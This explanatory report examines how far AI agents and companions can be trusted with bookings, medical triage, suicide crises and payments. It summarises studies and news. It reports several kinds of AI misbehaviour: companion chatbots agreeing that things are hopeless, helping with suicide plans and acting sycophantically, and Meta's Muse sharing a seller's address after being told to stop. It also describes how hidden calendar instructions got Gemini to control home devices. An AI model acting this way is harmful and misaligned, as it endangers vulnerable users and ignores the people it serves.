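| Sale of shares | Buy them back, possibly at a higher price and with tax to pay on the sale |
| Nonrefundable flight | Ask the airline for an exception |
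| Transfer to the wrong account | Ask the bank to recover it, which may be impossible |

A refund policy helps only if someone notices the mistake in time. Let s be the probability that they do, r the cost of undoing the mistake, and L the loss if it stands. The expected loss from a mistake is then

$$s \times r + (1-s) \times L$$

Suppose an agent books the $1,940 hotel for the wrong month, and the booking can be cancelled free before a deadline, using $5 worth of the traveller's time. If the traveller has a 90% chance of noticing the mistake before the deadline, the expected loss is 0.9 × $5 + 0.1 × $1,940 = $198.50. If reading the hotel's confirmation as soon as it arrives raises that chance to 99%, the expected loss falls to $24.35. Without free cancellation, the loss would be the full $1,940.

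The traveller can also use this to decide whether a refundable booking is worth the extra cost. Suppose it costs $60 more and, with a careful reading of the confirmation, reduces the expected loss from a mistake by about $1,916. It is then worth buying if the agent books the wrong hotel or dates more than about 3% of the time ($60 / $1,916). A traveller whose agent gets 5% of bookings wrong should therefore choose the refundable rate, but at 2% the cheaper rate is better unless there are other reasons to expect a change of plans.

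A bank transfer to a stranger has no refundable option, so a user would need much stronger evidence that an agent gets the account number right before letting it make one without asking.

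## How safe is it to act on an AI's health advice?

Acting on mistaken health advice can cause permanent harm, so it is more like making a bank transfer than booking a refundable hotel. The mistake can also go unnoticed, because people often recover after bad advice and get worse after good advice.

Triage is deciding how urgently someone needs care. Under-triage means recommending less urgent care than the patient's condition requires, and over-triage means recommending more urgent care than it requires. An unnecessary hospital trip wastes time and money, but a missed emergency can be fatal, so an overall accuracy figure, which counts both errors equally, is a poor guide to safety.

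### How ChatGPT Health handled emergencies

Two days after OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, researchers at Mount Sinai in New York began testing how urgently it would tell people to seek care. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues describe the test in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). They wrote two versions of each of 30 medical scenarios, one with only symptoms and history and the other with added findings such as blood tests. They then made 16 variants of each of these 60 vignettes by changing the patient's race and sex, whether there was a remark about how serious other people thought the symptoms were, and whether there was an obstacle such as poor insurance. This produced 960 responses.

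ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of care each time. Three physicians had already chosen the right level using medical guidelines. In half of the vignettes they accepted only one answer, and those gave the following results:

| Right level of care | Responses | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% |
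| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% |

Most of ChatGPT Health's errors on the mildest cases were harmless. It sent 83 of those 128 patients to a doctor unnecessarily, but none to an emergency department. Its errors on emergencies were far more worrying. In 33 of the 64 responses to emergencies (52%), it told the patient to see a doctor within 24–48 hours instead of going to an emergency department.

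Those 64 responses came from only four vignettes, which covered two conditions. One was a severe asthma attack. The other was diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood that can follow a missed insulin dose. The under-triage was very uneven:

| | With test results | Symptoms only |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

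Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The 52% error rate is an average of 88% for asthma and 16% for the other condition, and a different pair of conditions could have produced almost any figure. The researchers also tested four textbook emergencies: stroke, meningitis, a severe allergic reaction and a tear in the aorta. None of ChatGPT Health's 128 responses to those cases under-triaged the patient. Adding them to the original 64 would lower the rate to 17%, but that isn't the rate for real emergencies either, because it still depends on which conditions the researchers picked.

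Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT Health recognises classic emergencies but has trouble when the danger lies in how a condition is likely to progress. In one asthma case, it correctly explained that slightly raised carbon dioxide was an early sign that the patient wasn't breathing well enough, but then discounted the sign, partly because the patient could still speak in full sentences. Test results raised its accuracy from 55% to 78% across all the cases with one right answer, but they didn't help with the emergencies.

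### When a friend says it's nothing

People often mention what a friend or relative thinks of their symptoms. In the vignettes where two neighbouring levels of care were both reasonable, such a remark raised the share of responses with a changed recommendation fourfold, from 3.3% to 13.3%. The paper reports this as an odds ratio of 11.7, from a statistical model that allows for differences between vignettes, but that doesn't mean a change was 11.7 times as likely.

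The effect is real but less alarming than it sounds. Some of the remarks were falsely alarming rather than falsely reassuring, and only 21 of the 40 shifts were towards less urgent care. Of the 32 shifts that followed a remark, 30 stayed within the range the physicians considered acceptable. The remarks did not significantly affect under-triage in the vignettes with one right answer.

A remark that adds no medical information could still change the advice given to someone whose case is borderline. For example, a worried person might write "my husband says I'm overreacting."

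### Does the result depend on how the AI has to answer?

In the Mount Sinai test, ChatGPT Health had to pick a letter from A to D using only the information in the message, even if it would normally have asked a question first. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested how much these rules affected the results.

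They gave six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google one variant of each of the 60 vignettes, either in its original wording or rewritten to sound like a patient, with the same facts. The models answered either with a letter or in prose. Two of the six, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, then matched each prose answer to one of the four levels of care.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Acceptable answers, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
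|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original | Prose | 80.6% | 35% |
| Patient's | Letter | 84.4% | 21% |
| Patient's | Prose | 78.7% | 50% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but the under-triage rate for emergencies tripled between the first row and the last. The case of the patient with symptoms of ketoacidosis but no test results shows why. In prose, the models' advice to this patient was typically to check their blood sugar and ketones immediately, get seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't check.

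The four-level scale has no level for "get seen today" between "within 24–48 hours" and "now". The AI judges, who had instructions to score the main recommendation and ignore any conditions attached to it, often scored "get seen today" as "within 24–48 hours", which counted as under-triage. When the models that gave these answers had to respond to the same message by choosing a letter, they chose the emergency department in all 12 runs. Every under-triaged prose answer in the last row of the table scored only one level too low.

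Scoring "get seen today" as though it meant "within two days" marks the models down unfairly, but "get seen today" is still less urgent than "go now". A patient who has a meter and uses it may reach hospital within the hour, while one who reads only the first line may book an appointment for late afternoon. In the study by Bean and colleagues, people lost a lot of correct information between the chatbot's reply and their own decision, and an answer with three conditions contains more information that they could miss.

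In about 60% of the prose answers, the advice depended on something the model didn't know, and 37% of the answers asked the patient a question. A fairer test would give the model scripted answers to its questions and score the advice at the end of the conversation. Fraile Navarro and colleagues call this the most important missing experiment in the field, and say their own work lacks it too.

### What is left of each claim?

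Difficulty scoring prose can't explain the original 52%, because ChatGPT Health picked the letters itself. Having to pick a letter may still have affected its choices. In a separate experiment using an asthma case created by Fraile Navarro's team, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 runs when it had to give a letter and in all 25 when it could write freely. GPT-5.2 recommended it in 4 runs with letters and all 25 without. Two Claude models were right in all 25 runs either way. Requiring letters therefore made some models look worse in this experiment, but it made the models look better in the larger one.

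The replication didn't test ChatGPT Health, which wasn't available where the researchers worked, and it used only one of the 16 variants of each vignette. In the Mount Sinai data, ChatGPT Health gave acceptable answers to those same variants 80.0% of the time, close to the six models' 81.8%. It under-triaged one of the four emergencies. The six models' 17% under-triage rate should therefore be compared with one in four, not with 52%, though four answers are too few for a precise comparison.

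The 52% figure doesn't hold up as a general rate at which AI misses emergencies, but a narrower finding does. In January 2026, ChatGPT Health repeatedly told a patient to wait a day or two with an asthma attack that three physicians considered an emergency. When given only the symptoms, the six other models also sent that patient to the emergency department in a third of runs or fewer, in every format.

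This could be a weakness the models share, or the physicians' answer could be too strict. The doctor who checked a sample of the replication's results didn't think the patient in the asthma case had to go to an emergency department. If doctors disagree about a case, an AI's answer to it is weak evidence that its advice is unsafe.

The replication shows convincingly that the format can change the measured failure rate. But the models wrote a new answer for each format, so the study can't fully separate changes in the advice from changes in the scoring. It also doesn't show that the advice is safe. In the title of an earlier version, the researchers attributed the failures to the format and "not model capability", but they have since softened this to "not only".

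### Other emergencies, other results

Later tests suggest that AI also handles breathing problems other than asthma badly. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a study from November 2026, compared three models on patients' questions about respiratory illness. GPT-5.5 gave the most acceptable answers and was the most consistent. All three models still underestimated how urgently some patients needed care and missed warning signs, especially in acute, high-risk cases.

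Results were better for cancer patients. In *The Potential of Large Language Models in Gynecologic Oncology Telephone Triage*, three public models recognised every urgent case when asked whether a patient could safely stay at home. Their mistakes were on milder cases, and some were overcautious, such as recommending prompt evaluation after a single episode of vomiting.

A fair test also compares the AI with whatever else the patient could use. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* (Brown, 2025) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and NHS 111 online, England's official symptom checker, on ten cases. Both AI models recognised all five emergencies. NHS 111 missed one, acute glaucoma, and told the patient to expect a call from a nurse. But both AI models sent a patient with a kidney infection to hospital when guidelines allowed a visit to a family doctor.

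This is encouraging for people who would otherwise use an online checklist, but five emergencies is a very small sample. An AI that missed 45% of such cases would still get all five right about 5% of the time.

### Advice that leaves something out

Triage is only one part of medical advice. A patient may also need a test, a change of medicine or a warning about what to watch for. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) measured how often AI recommendations could cause harm across this wider range of decisions.

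The researchers started with questions that family doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists, and altered the details so that nobody could identify the patients. This gave them 100 cases in ten specialties, from heart disease to allergies. Doctors also approved ten variations on each case that shouldn't change the advice, such as an extra item of medical history.

The researchers listed 4,249 actions a doctor might take across the 100 cases. Three physicians independently rated each action from 1 to 9. A high score meant the doctor should take the action and omitting it could harm the patient, while a low score meant taking it could cause harm. Scores of 1 and 9 indicated severe harm, and an error counted as severe only if all three physicians rated it so.

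The team tested 20 recent general-purpose models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. Depending on the system, 2.9% to 24.6% of cases contained at least one potentially severe error, and the clinical tools had the lowest rates. All the systems did worse on the variations, even though the right advice was the same.

More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, meaning that the AI left out something the patient needed. In the rest, it recommended something harmful. A patient might notice a harmful recommendation, for instance if a pharmacist questions the dose. Omissions are much harder to spot, because advice without a crucial blood test can look just as complete as advice that includes it.

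One of the cases shows how much the advice can depend on the model. A 68-year-old woman with advanced skin cancer had a severe reaction to an infusion of the drug nivolumab and wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised withholding the next dose, contacting her cancer specialist and referring her urgently to an allergist. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, advised that she could reasonably go ahead with a slower infusion and drugs to reduce the reaction. Both answers sounded professional, and she would have had no easy way to tell which was safer.

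The percentages don't measure actual injury. The AI program that graded the answers often counted an action as missing if the answer only implied it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might have added without being told. On the other hand, requiring all three physicians to agree kept some serious errors out of the severe category.

The researchers scored an imaginary adviser who recommended nothing and found potential for severe harm in 37% of cases. Every model did better, but doing nothing is the right comparison only for someone who can't get medical help.

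Human review helps, though less than one might expect. In a randomised part of the study, 101 physicians wrote treatment plans with and without access to AI. Their plans were better with it, but they often left out the AI's good suggestions and still scored below many of the AI systems working alone. If they had used everything GPT-5.4 suggested, the combined plans would have scored higher than both the physicians' plans and the AI's, because doctors and AI made different mistakes.

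A patient can't review the advice the way a physician can. The models also received each case as a doctor's summary with relevant history and test results, which is much more information than a patient typing on a phone will supply.

Consumer health products have similar problems. Google's personal health agent outperformed its general chatbot, Gemini, on personal health tasks, but 17% of the agent's summaries had safety gaps, according to Diaz (2026) in *Google's health AI agent tops Gemini but carries safety gaps*.

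### What has happened with real patients?

Studies of real patients could avoid many of these problems, but few exist. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* (Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues, 2026) found only four studies that followed real patients using AI triage in primary care. Under-triage rates ranged from 2% to 17.2%, and none of the studies reported a serious adverse event caused by the AI.

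The lack of reported adverse events offers little reassurance because none of the four studies assessed them. All four also tested older tools that follow fixed rules or decision trees, rather than language models like those behind today's AI companions.

The studies at the two ends of the range also counted different things. A Finnish study counted every case in which the tool recommended less urgent care than a nurse did, 151 of 877. It considered only 21 of its cases potentially unsafe, and a review of those 21 found no patient whose safety had suffered. A Canadian study counted under-triage only when it could have caused harm, and found 9 cases among 581 patients.

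Alamoudi and colleagues combined three of the studies and estimated under-triage at 5%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0% to 92%, which excludes almost nothing. They present the estimate only as a starting point for further research.

The best evidence on a language model comes from a clinic in Boston, where Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues tested Google's medical system AMIE on people who had booked urgent appointments (*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, 2026). *The Lancet* has since published the study, as Schaekermann announced in October (*Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*, 2026).

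Patients chatted with AMIE up to five days before their appointments. It asked about their symptoms and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor. A physician watched every chat live and had instructions to stop it if it might cause harm or if the patient became very distressed or asked to end it. Of the 100 patients who finished their chats, 98 attended their appointments.

The physicians didn't have to stop any of the chats. In 90% of cases, AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the one that doctors settled on eight weeks later, and its first choice was right in 56%. Physicians who didn't know which plans came from AMIE rated its treatment plans about as safe as the doctors' plans, though less practical and less cost-effective. This is a strong result for a system that couldn't examine the patients or read their medical records.

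The result is harder to apply to someone alone at home because physicians supervised the chats live. In three chats, the supervising physician added or corrected something. One had to explain when the patient should seek emergency care, which the AI had left out. Omissions of this kind were common in the NOHARM study. Another asked further questions to rule out an emergency. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that physicians corrected or added to as many as six chats.

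AMIE's confidence wouldn't have helped patients decide when to trust it. AMIE became more confident as the conversations went on, but it was no more confident when its diagnoses were right than when they were wrong. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study.

### What can 100 conversations rule out?

If none of 100 chats needs to be stopped, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that fewer than about 3% of similar chats would need stopping. A system that needed stopping in one of every 100 chats on average would still have a 37% chance of completing the study without a stop.

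Even that limit applies only to patients like those in the study. Clinic staff had already screened out anyone who needed emergency care, and the researchers excluded people who were pregnant or had come about their mental health. AMIE didn't send anyone to an emergency department, so the study provides no real-world evidence on whether it would send a patient who needed to go.

The Canadian study did include ten emergencies, and its tool recognised all of them. For such small numbers, an exact calculation works better than the rule of three. The highest miss rate still plausible at 95% confidence is

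$$1 - 0.05^{1/10} \approx 0.26$$

A tool that missed a quarter of emergencies could therefore have had the same perfect record.

### What evidence would an urgency decision need?

Someone whose AI companion has just said that they don't need hospital wants to know how likely it is to be wrong. The answer depends on the AI's miss rate and on how common emergencies are among the people asking. If e is the share of users who have an emergency, m is the share of emergencies the AI misses, and f is the share of other users it sends to hospital unnecessarily, the chance that a reassured user has an emergency is

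$$\frac{e \times m}{e \times m + (1-e)(1-f)}$$

Suppose an AI misses half of all emergencies and never sends anyone to hospital unnecessarily. If one user in 100 has an emergency, about one in 199 of the people it reassures is in danger. If one in ten has an emergency, as might happen among people asking about chest pain, the figure is one in 19. Tests on invented cases can estimate how often the AI misses emergencies and how often it sends people to hospital unnecessarily. They can't estimate how common emergencies are among its users, because the researchers decide how many to include.

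The estimate of m would also have to be much better. To show that an AI misses fewer than 1% of emergencies, researchers would need about 300 real emergencies without a miss. If one conversation in 100 involves an emergency, that means following about 30,000 conversations and finding out what happened to the patients. The emergencies would also have to be varied, since an AI that recognises 300 strokes could still miss an asthma attack.

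Researchers would then have to show that people do better with the AI than without it. Suppose people currently fail to seek urgent help in 20% of emergencies, and an AI could reduce this to 15%. A common rule of thumb for the number needed in each group of a randomised trial is

$$n \approx \frac{16\,\bar{p}\,(1-\bar{p})}{d^2} = \frac{16 \times 0.175 \times 0.825}{0.05^2} \approx 924$$

where $\bar{p}$ is the average of the two rates and d is the difference between them. With one emergency per 100 users, the two groups together would need about 185,000 people. No clinic could run that trial, but far more people than that ask ChatGPT about health every week. The larger obstacle is linking conversations to medical records, with the users' consent, to find out who was really ill.

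Until someone does this, advice to seek urgent care is much safer to follow than advice to wait. If the advice to seek care is wrong, the usual result is an unnecessary visit. A person with worsening symptoms who is told they can wait should check with a nurse or doctor.

### What would a medication decision need?

The evidence on medicines is even weaker. The Mount Sinai study tested only how well the AI judged urgency, and patients in Boston never saw AMIE's treatment plans. The NOHARM study covered medicines, but it graded written advice on cases that doctors had described. None of these studies followed patients who started, stopped or changed a medicine because an AI told them to.

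A study of whether an AI's health advice is safe to act on would have to check whether the AI had, or asked for, information about the patient's other medicines, allergies, kidney function and possible pregnancy. It would need to record what the patient took, since someone can misread a correct dose. It would also have to continue for weeks or months, because a patient who stops taking a blood thinner may have no symptoms until a stroke.

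To show that an AI's medication advice seriously harms fewer than one patient in 1,000, researchers would have to follow about 3,000 patients and see no cases of serious harm. The AI could also change during such a long study. In Boston, the researchers had to replace AMIE's underlying model halfway through because it was responding too slowly. They expected little loss of quality, but a patient deciding whether to double a dose would need to know that someone had checked the new model's quality.

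## Can an AI companion be relied on in a crisis or to protect someone's physical safety?

A person in a suicidal crisis may have told only their AI companion, and may be in no state to check its advice the way someone might check advice about a medicine with a pharmacist. To protect that person, the companion has to recognise the danger, respond without making it worse, and help bring in another person.

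An AI companion can refer someone to a crisis line while the people who could help don't know that person is in danger. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who confided in ChatGPT for months as though it were a therapist. ChatGPT recommended 988, the US crisis line for calls and texts, but it is unclear whether she contacted it. Her parents, best friend and human therapist didn't know that she was suicidal. She died in February 2025.

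### A help banner that came and went

ChatGPT Health can show a "Help is available" banner with a link to 988. In a January 2026 study, Ramaswamy and colleagues tested when the banner appeared. It appeared in all 16 responses to an invented 27-year-old patient who had been having suicidal thoughts for weeks and had thought of a method. When the researchers added normal blood test results to his message, it appeared in none of 16, although such results don't make a suicidal person any safer.

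The researchers extended the experiment to 14 vignettes, which described seven suicidal patients with and without test results. The banner appeared for only four vignettes and was missing from all 160 responses to the other ten. It appeared for one of the six vignettes in which the patient had a method in mind and three of the eight in which the patient didn't. A doctor would want the opposite pattern, though with so few vignettes the difference could be chance.

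ChatGPT Health told the 27-year-old to see a doctor within 24–48 hours whether or not he had test results, which the physicians considered acceptable. So the missing banner didn't mean that ChatGPT Health had missed the danger. The failure was in the separate feature meant to show him a crisis line.

Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that this unpredictability is itself harmful, because users can't learn when to rely on the safeguard. If the banner never appeared, people would know to keep the number somewhere else. But someone who has seen it before may take its absence as a sign that things are less serious, and a parent who sees it once while trying the product may wrongly conclude that it will be there when their child needs it.

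### Hints and long conversations

Chatbots have become much better at responding to direct statements such as "I want to end it", according to *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a review of research on young people. They have more trouble with hints. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026) cites a test in which DeepSeek-R1 responded appropriately to 96.1% of explicit suicidal statements but only 51.9% of implicit ones.

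In an experiment from the same paper, three assistants received identical messages either in a single prompt or one at a time over five turns. They intervened appropriately in 87.5% of the single-prompt conversations but only 50.0% of the five-turn ones. The assistants could evidently recognise the danger when they had all the evidence at once, but people often reveal a crisis gradually.

A chatbot's safe first reply is also weak evidence that its later replies will be safe. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026. The scripted user opened every conversation by disclosing suicidal thoughts, and the first reply recommended outside help in 99.7% of them. The user then declined that help up to ten times. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending it through an average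 of 9.94 refusals, while Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped after the first. In all five cases where the researchers tested two versions of a chatbot, the newer one stopped recommending help sooner.

A model can stop repeating referrals and still pay attention to the danger. The Claude models rarely repeated a referral, but they asked about the user's safety in nearly every reply while the user was refusing help. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept repeating referrals but rarely asked about safety, doing so in only 0.7% of its replies once the user had changed the subject. Nobody has tested which approach leads more people to get help, and repeating a phone number ten times could drive some of them away.

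Of the 8,818 chatbot replies that urged the user to seek help, only 2% asked what was stopping them. That question is central to how suicide-prevention courses teach ordinary people to persuade someone to accept help. The chatbots that stopped recommending help soonest were also the most likely to present themselves as the user's support. The researchers tested the models without the extra instructions and safety features that consumer apps may add, so the apps could behave differently.

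*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) looked more closely at what the replies contained. Clinicians wrote the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm and listed what a good reply to each should include. The median model of the 25 tested met 82.5% of the criteria for recognising the crisis but only 46.0% of those for calming it.

In 35.3% of the conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis, it left out at least one step that the clinicians wanted for getting the person help. The researchers examined 200 of these conversations and found that only 5.5% offered no route to human help, or about 2% of all recognised crises. Most of the rest gave guidance that was incomplete or too general. In 21% of the longer conversations they examined, the model had mentioned a source of help earlier but left it out of its final reply.

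One model's safety filter was poorly targeted. The model returned no text in 34.2% of conversations where someone was becoming more agitated, but in only 0.8% of those about planning a suicide. A test that rewarded refusals would have scored each empty response as a success.

### Are companion apps worse than general chatbots?

AI companion apps have a poor record of responding to crises. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* summarises research in which experimenters sent more than 1,000 crisis messages to five companion apps, and more than half of the replies were unhelpful or risky.

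Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, compared companion apps with general chatbots between May and July 2026. An AI model played six people in crisis, including teenagers and an elderly widow, in 960 conversations of 20 turns each. Another model, GPT-5.4, then marked harmful behaviour such as agreeing that things were hopeless or helping with a plan. Some conversations contained at least five instances:

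| Product | Conversations with five or more harmful instances |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, three characters | 85.0% to 92.5% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

Even Claude Sonnet 5 did something harmful at least once in 46.7% of its conversations. The companion apps also rarely made crisis referrals, scoring 5.4% compared with 82.9% for the general chatbots.

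A companion that notices distress may still be dangerous. Grok recognised the crisis in 85.0% of conversations but was about as harmful as Replika, and every one of its conversations about explicit suicide plans contained at least five harmful instances. Grok is also a general chatbot, so staying away from apps sold as companions wouldn't be enough to avoid the problem.

The exact percentages are less certain than the large gaps between products. Six experts checked the definitions of harmful behaviour, but they didn't check how accurately GPT-5.4 applied them to the conversations. OpenAI makes both GPT-5.4 and one of the models being evaluated. One of the three Character.AI characters was a deliberately hostile "bully", though the "best friend" did almost as badly.

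These conversations were also far shorter than some real ones, such as Rottenberg's exchanges with ChatGPT, which ran to nearly 1,800 pages. Rein and colleagues collected 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each, in which trained testers tried to make one Gemini model fail. Eighteen contained at least one violation, most often sycophancy. Because the testers were trying to cause failures, the result doesn't show how often ordinary users encounter them. All of these studies are about suicide and self-harm, so they don't show how well a companion would handle a user's threat to hurt someone else.

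### What families allege

Several families have gone to court over deaths that they blame on chatbots. Their accounts are allegations:

- A Florida mother says that a Character.AI chatbot encouraged her 14-year-old son to kill himself. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle her lawsuit in January 2026.
- A 2025 suit says that a teenager told ChatGPT about four earlier suicide attempts and that it then helped him plan his death, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT can reach out to a friend if you're at risk*.
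- CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* reports a mother's claim that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death.
- Liao and colleagues mention a suit alleging that Google's Gemini drove a man to suicide.
- In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group, announced a suit against OpenAI over the death of a 15-year-old.
- Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* covers a different kind of harm. A woman's parents say that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping her alive.

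*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that California's courts have combined many of the suits against OpenAI into one proceeding. Nine states have also sued the company, eight of them on 14 October 2026. Rottenberg's parents chose not to sue.

The lawsuits can't show how common such deaths are or whether the people who died would have lived without the chatbot. Some concern older models that companies have since replaced.

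### What companies have changed

OpenAI introduced parental controls in 2025 that can alert parents when a teenager shows signs of acute distress. It also began sending some sensitive conversations to slower models that reason before they answer. In May 2026 it added a feature for adults (*Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, OpenAI, 2026). A user names one adult, who must accept the role within a week. If an automated system detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user it may notify the contact. Trained staff then review the situation, and OpenAI aims to complete each review within an hour. If they agree the risk is serious, the contact gets a short message that explains the general concern but leaves out the conversation.

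This feature is the most direct attempt so far to bring in another person, but it works only for people who have set it up. When NPR tested it for *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), a new user completed sign-up without hearing about it. When she asked about it, ChatGPT's voice mode at first suggested she was thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that the feature doesn't yet work in voice conversations, and reported "good adoption" but gave no figures.

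The psychologist Jennifer Lockman told NPR that people who are seriously thinking about suicide often believe they are a burden to others and may be reluctant to name anyone. Automatically calling a relative or an ambulance would reach these people too, but it would also lead to calls about a great many people who are in no danger.

### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is a true emergency. A detector catches 95% of emergencies and wrongly flags 1% of other conversations. The chance that any given alarm is real is

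$$\frac{0.0001 \times 0.95}{0.0001 \times 0.95 + 0.9999 \times 0.01} \approx 0.0094$$

In a million conversations that include 100 emergencies, the detector finds 95 of the emergencies and raises 9,999 false alarms, so less than 1% of its alarms are right. For half of its alarms to be right, it could wrongly flag only about one in 10,500 ordinary conversations.

The same families would also keep getting false alarms. Someone who has 1,000 conversations a year would set off about ten. A crime novelist might set off far more, and relatives who got that many calls would soon stop taking them seriously.

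Emergencies may be more common than this example assumes. OpenAI found in 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent in a given week. If the same detector judged each user once a week, about one in eight alarms would be correct. But with 900 million users, it would wrongly flag about 9 million people every week.

A false alarm does little harm if it only shows a banner, so a company can reasonably show one even when the risk is low. Calls to relatives are harder to justify. Many people would accept 105 needless phone calls to save a life, but not every correct alarm saves one. A call could also reveal a secret to an abusive partner. Sending police to someone's door is riskier still, and ambulance crews have limited time. People who expect their companion to call the police may also stop telling it when they are in danger.

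Human review makes the alarms much more accurate. If reviewers confirmed 90% of the real emergencies the detector flagged but only 2% of the false alarms, they would send about 86 correct notifications and 200 mistaken ones, so about 30% would be right. But detection and review together would miss about 14 of the 100 emergencies, compared with 5 for the detector alone. Reviewers would also have to look into about 10,000 private conversations in which nobody was in danger.

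Trusted Contact reduces these harms by letting users choose the contact and by withholding the transcript. A mistaken message to a chosen friend may lead only to an awkward phone call. To call emergency services automatically, the company would need much better evidence and the user's location.

### A stranger at the door

A companion can also put people in danger while doing an ordinary errand, as Muse did when it gave Matt Robb's home address to a buyer. Chatbots Behaving Badly reports that, by Robb's account, he then explicitly told Muse to stop sharing the address, but it sent the address again when he had friends test it. This is one user's account, but if it is right, the second disclosure is more worrying than the first, because an unclear permission could explain the first but not why Muse failed to follow a direct instruction.

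The buyer and his family were at risk too. He believed throughout that he was talking to Robb, according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026), which summarises a *Guardian* report.

Disclosing an address even once could be catastrophic for someone hiding from a violent former partner, although nobody was hurt in this case and many people give buyers their address themselves. Telling the agent to keep the address secret is a weak safeguard if it might not follow the instruction. It is much safer never to give the agent the address, which a seller can do by choosing a public meeting place.

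There is much less evidence on agents that control locks, share someone's location or look after them on a journey. In 2025, security researchers hid instructions in calendar invitations and got Google's Gemini to open the shutters and turn on the boiler in a flat in Tel Aviv. Google has since added defences, but the demonstration showed that an outsider could use text to control equipment in someone's home. Tests of AI travel agents mostly check whether the booking is correct, so an agent could pass them and still leave a traveller alone at a closed station at two in the morning.

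### When nobody else is listening

For some people, the only realistic alternative to an AI companion, which is free, nonjudgmental and available at three in the morning, is having nobody to talk to. In a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, 3%, or about 30 people, said that it had stopped them from acting on suicidal thoughts or had ended those thoughts, according to *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*. The survey relied on their own accounts and had no comparison group, so it can't show what would have happened without Replika. It also couldn't have included anyone who had died. Even with these limits, the students' belief that a companion helped keep them alive shouldn't be dismissed.

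The same review describes stronger evidence for a narrower tool, Jaspr Health, which is a tablet app for suicidal patients in emergency departments. In a small randomised trial, patients who used it received more of the recommended care and were less agitated than those who didn't. These patients were already in hospital, so the app didn't have to find someone to help them or persuade them to go.

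A companion at home might lead someone to a human listener or replace one. Rottenberg's mother believes that ChatGPT kept her daughter from opening up to other people. A randomised trial could compare a companion that only listens with one that also asks what makes it hard to tell another person and helps the user write the first message to them. The trial would have to measure whether people got help and whether they came to harm, as well as whether they liked the conversation.

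Until such a trial exists, a companion is safer as an extra listener than as the person's only protection. People who had lived through suicidal crises told the psychologist Ursula Whiteside that they wanted to choose a contact in advance, while they were thinking clearly. Someone can do this without an app by asking a friend if it's okay to call at three in the morning.

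## Do approvals and spending limits make delegation safe?

Personal agents usually ask before they spend money, and some will soon let users set spending limits instead. These controls stop some mistakes completely and do nothing about others, as ChatGPT Wallet shows. OpenAI launched it on 13 November 2026 for ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States, and describes it in *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) as the first wallet that both keeps card details from the agent and requires a security check for every purchase.

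### How an agent pays with ChatGPT Wallet

Suppose the Lisbon traveller's dot has found a hotel for $1,940, and the traveller has already added a card to the Wallet. According to *OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet lets its AI agents shop without seeing your card* (Constantin, 2026), the traveller reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves the purchase with a face or fingerprint check. The card network issues a payment token, which is a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date. The dot pays with the token, and the charge goes to the real card. The approval leaves a record of what the traveller allowed.

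| Step | What it can stop | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the card once | The agent leaking the card number, since it never has it | The agent choosing the wrong hotel |
| Reviewing the items, total and card | A wrong item or price, if the user reads the screen | Anything the screen leaves out, such as a better hotel |
| Face or fingerprint check | A purchase by a thief, or by the agent alone | A purchase the user approves without reading |
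| Payment token | The shop, or someone who hacks it, getting the real card number | A correct charge for the wrong dates |
| Record of the approval | A later argument about whether the user approved | The mistake itself |

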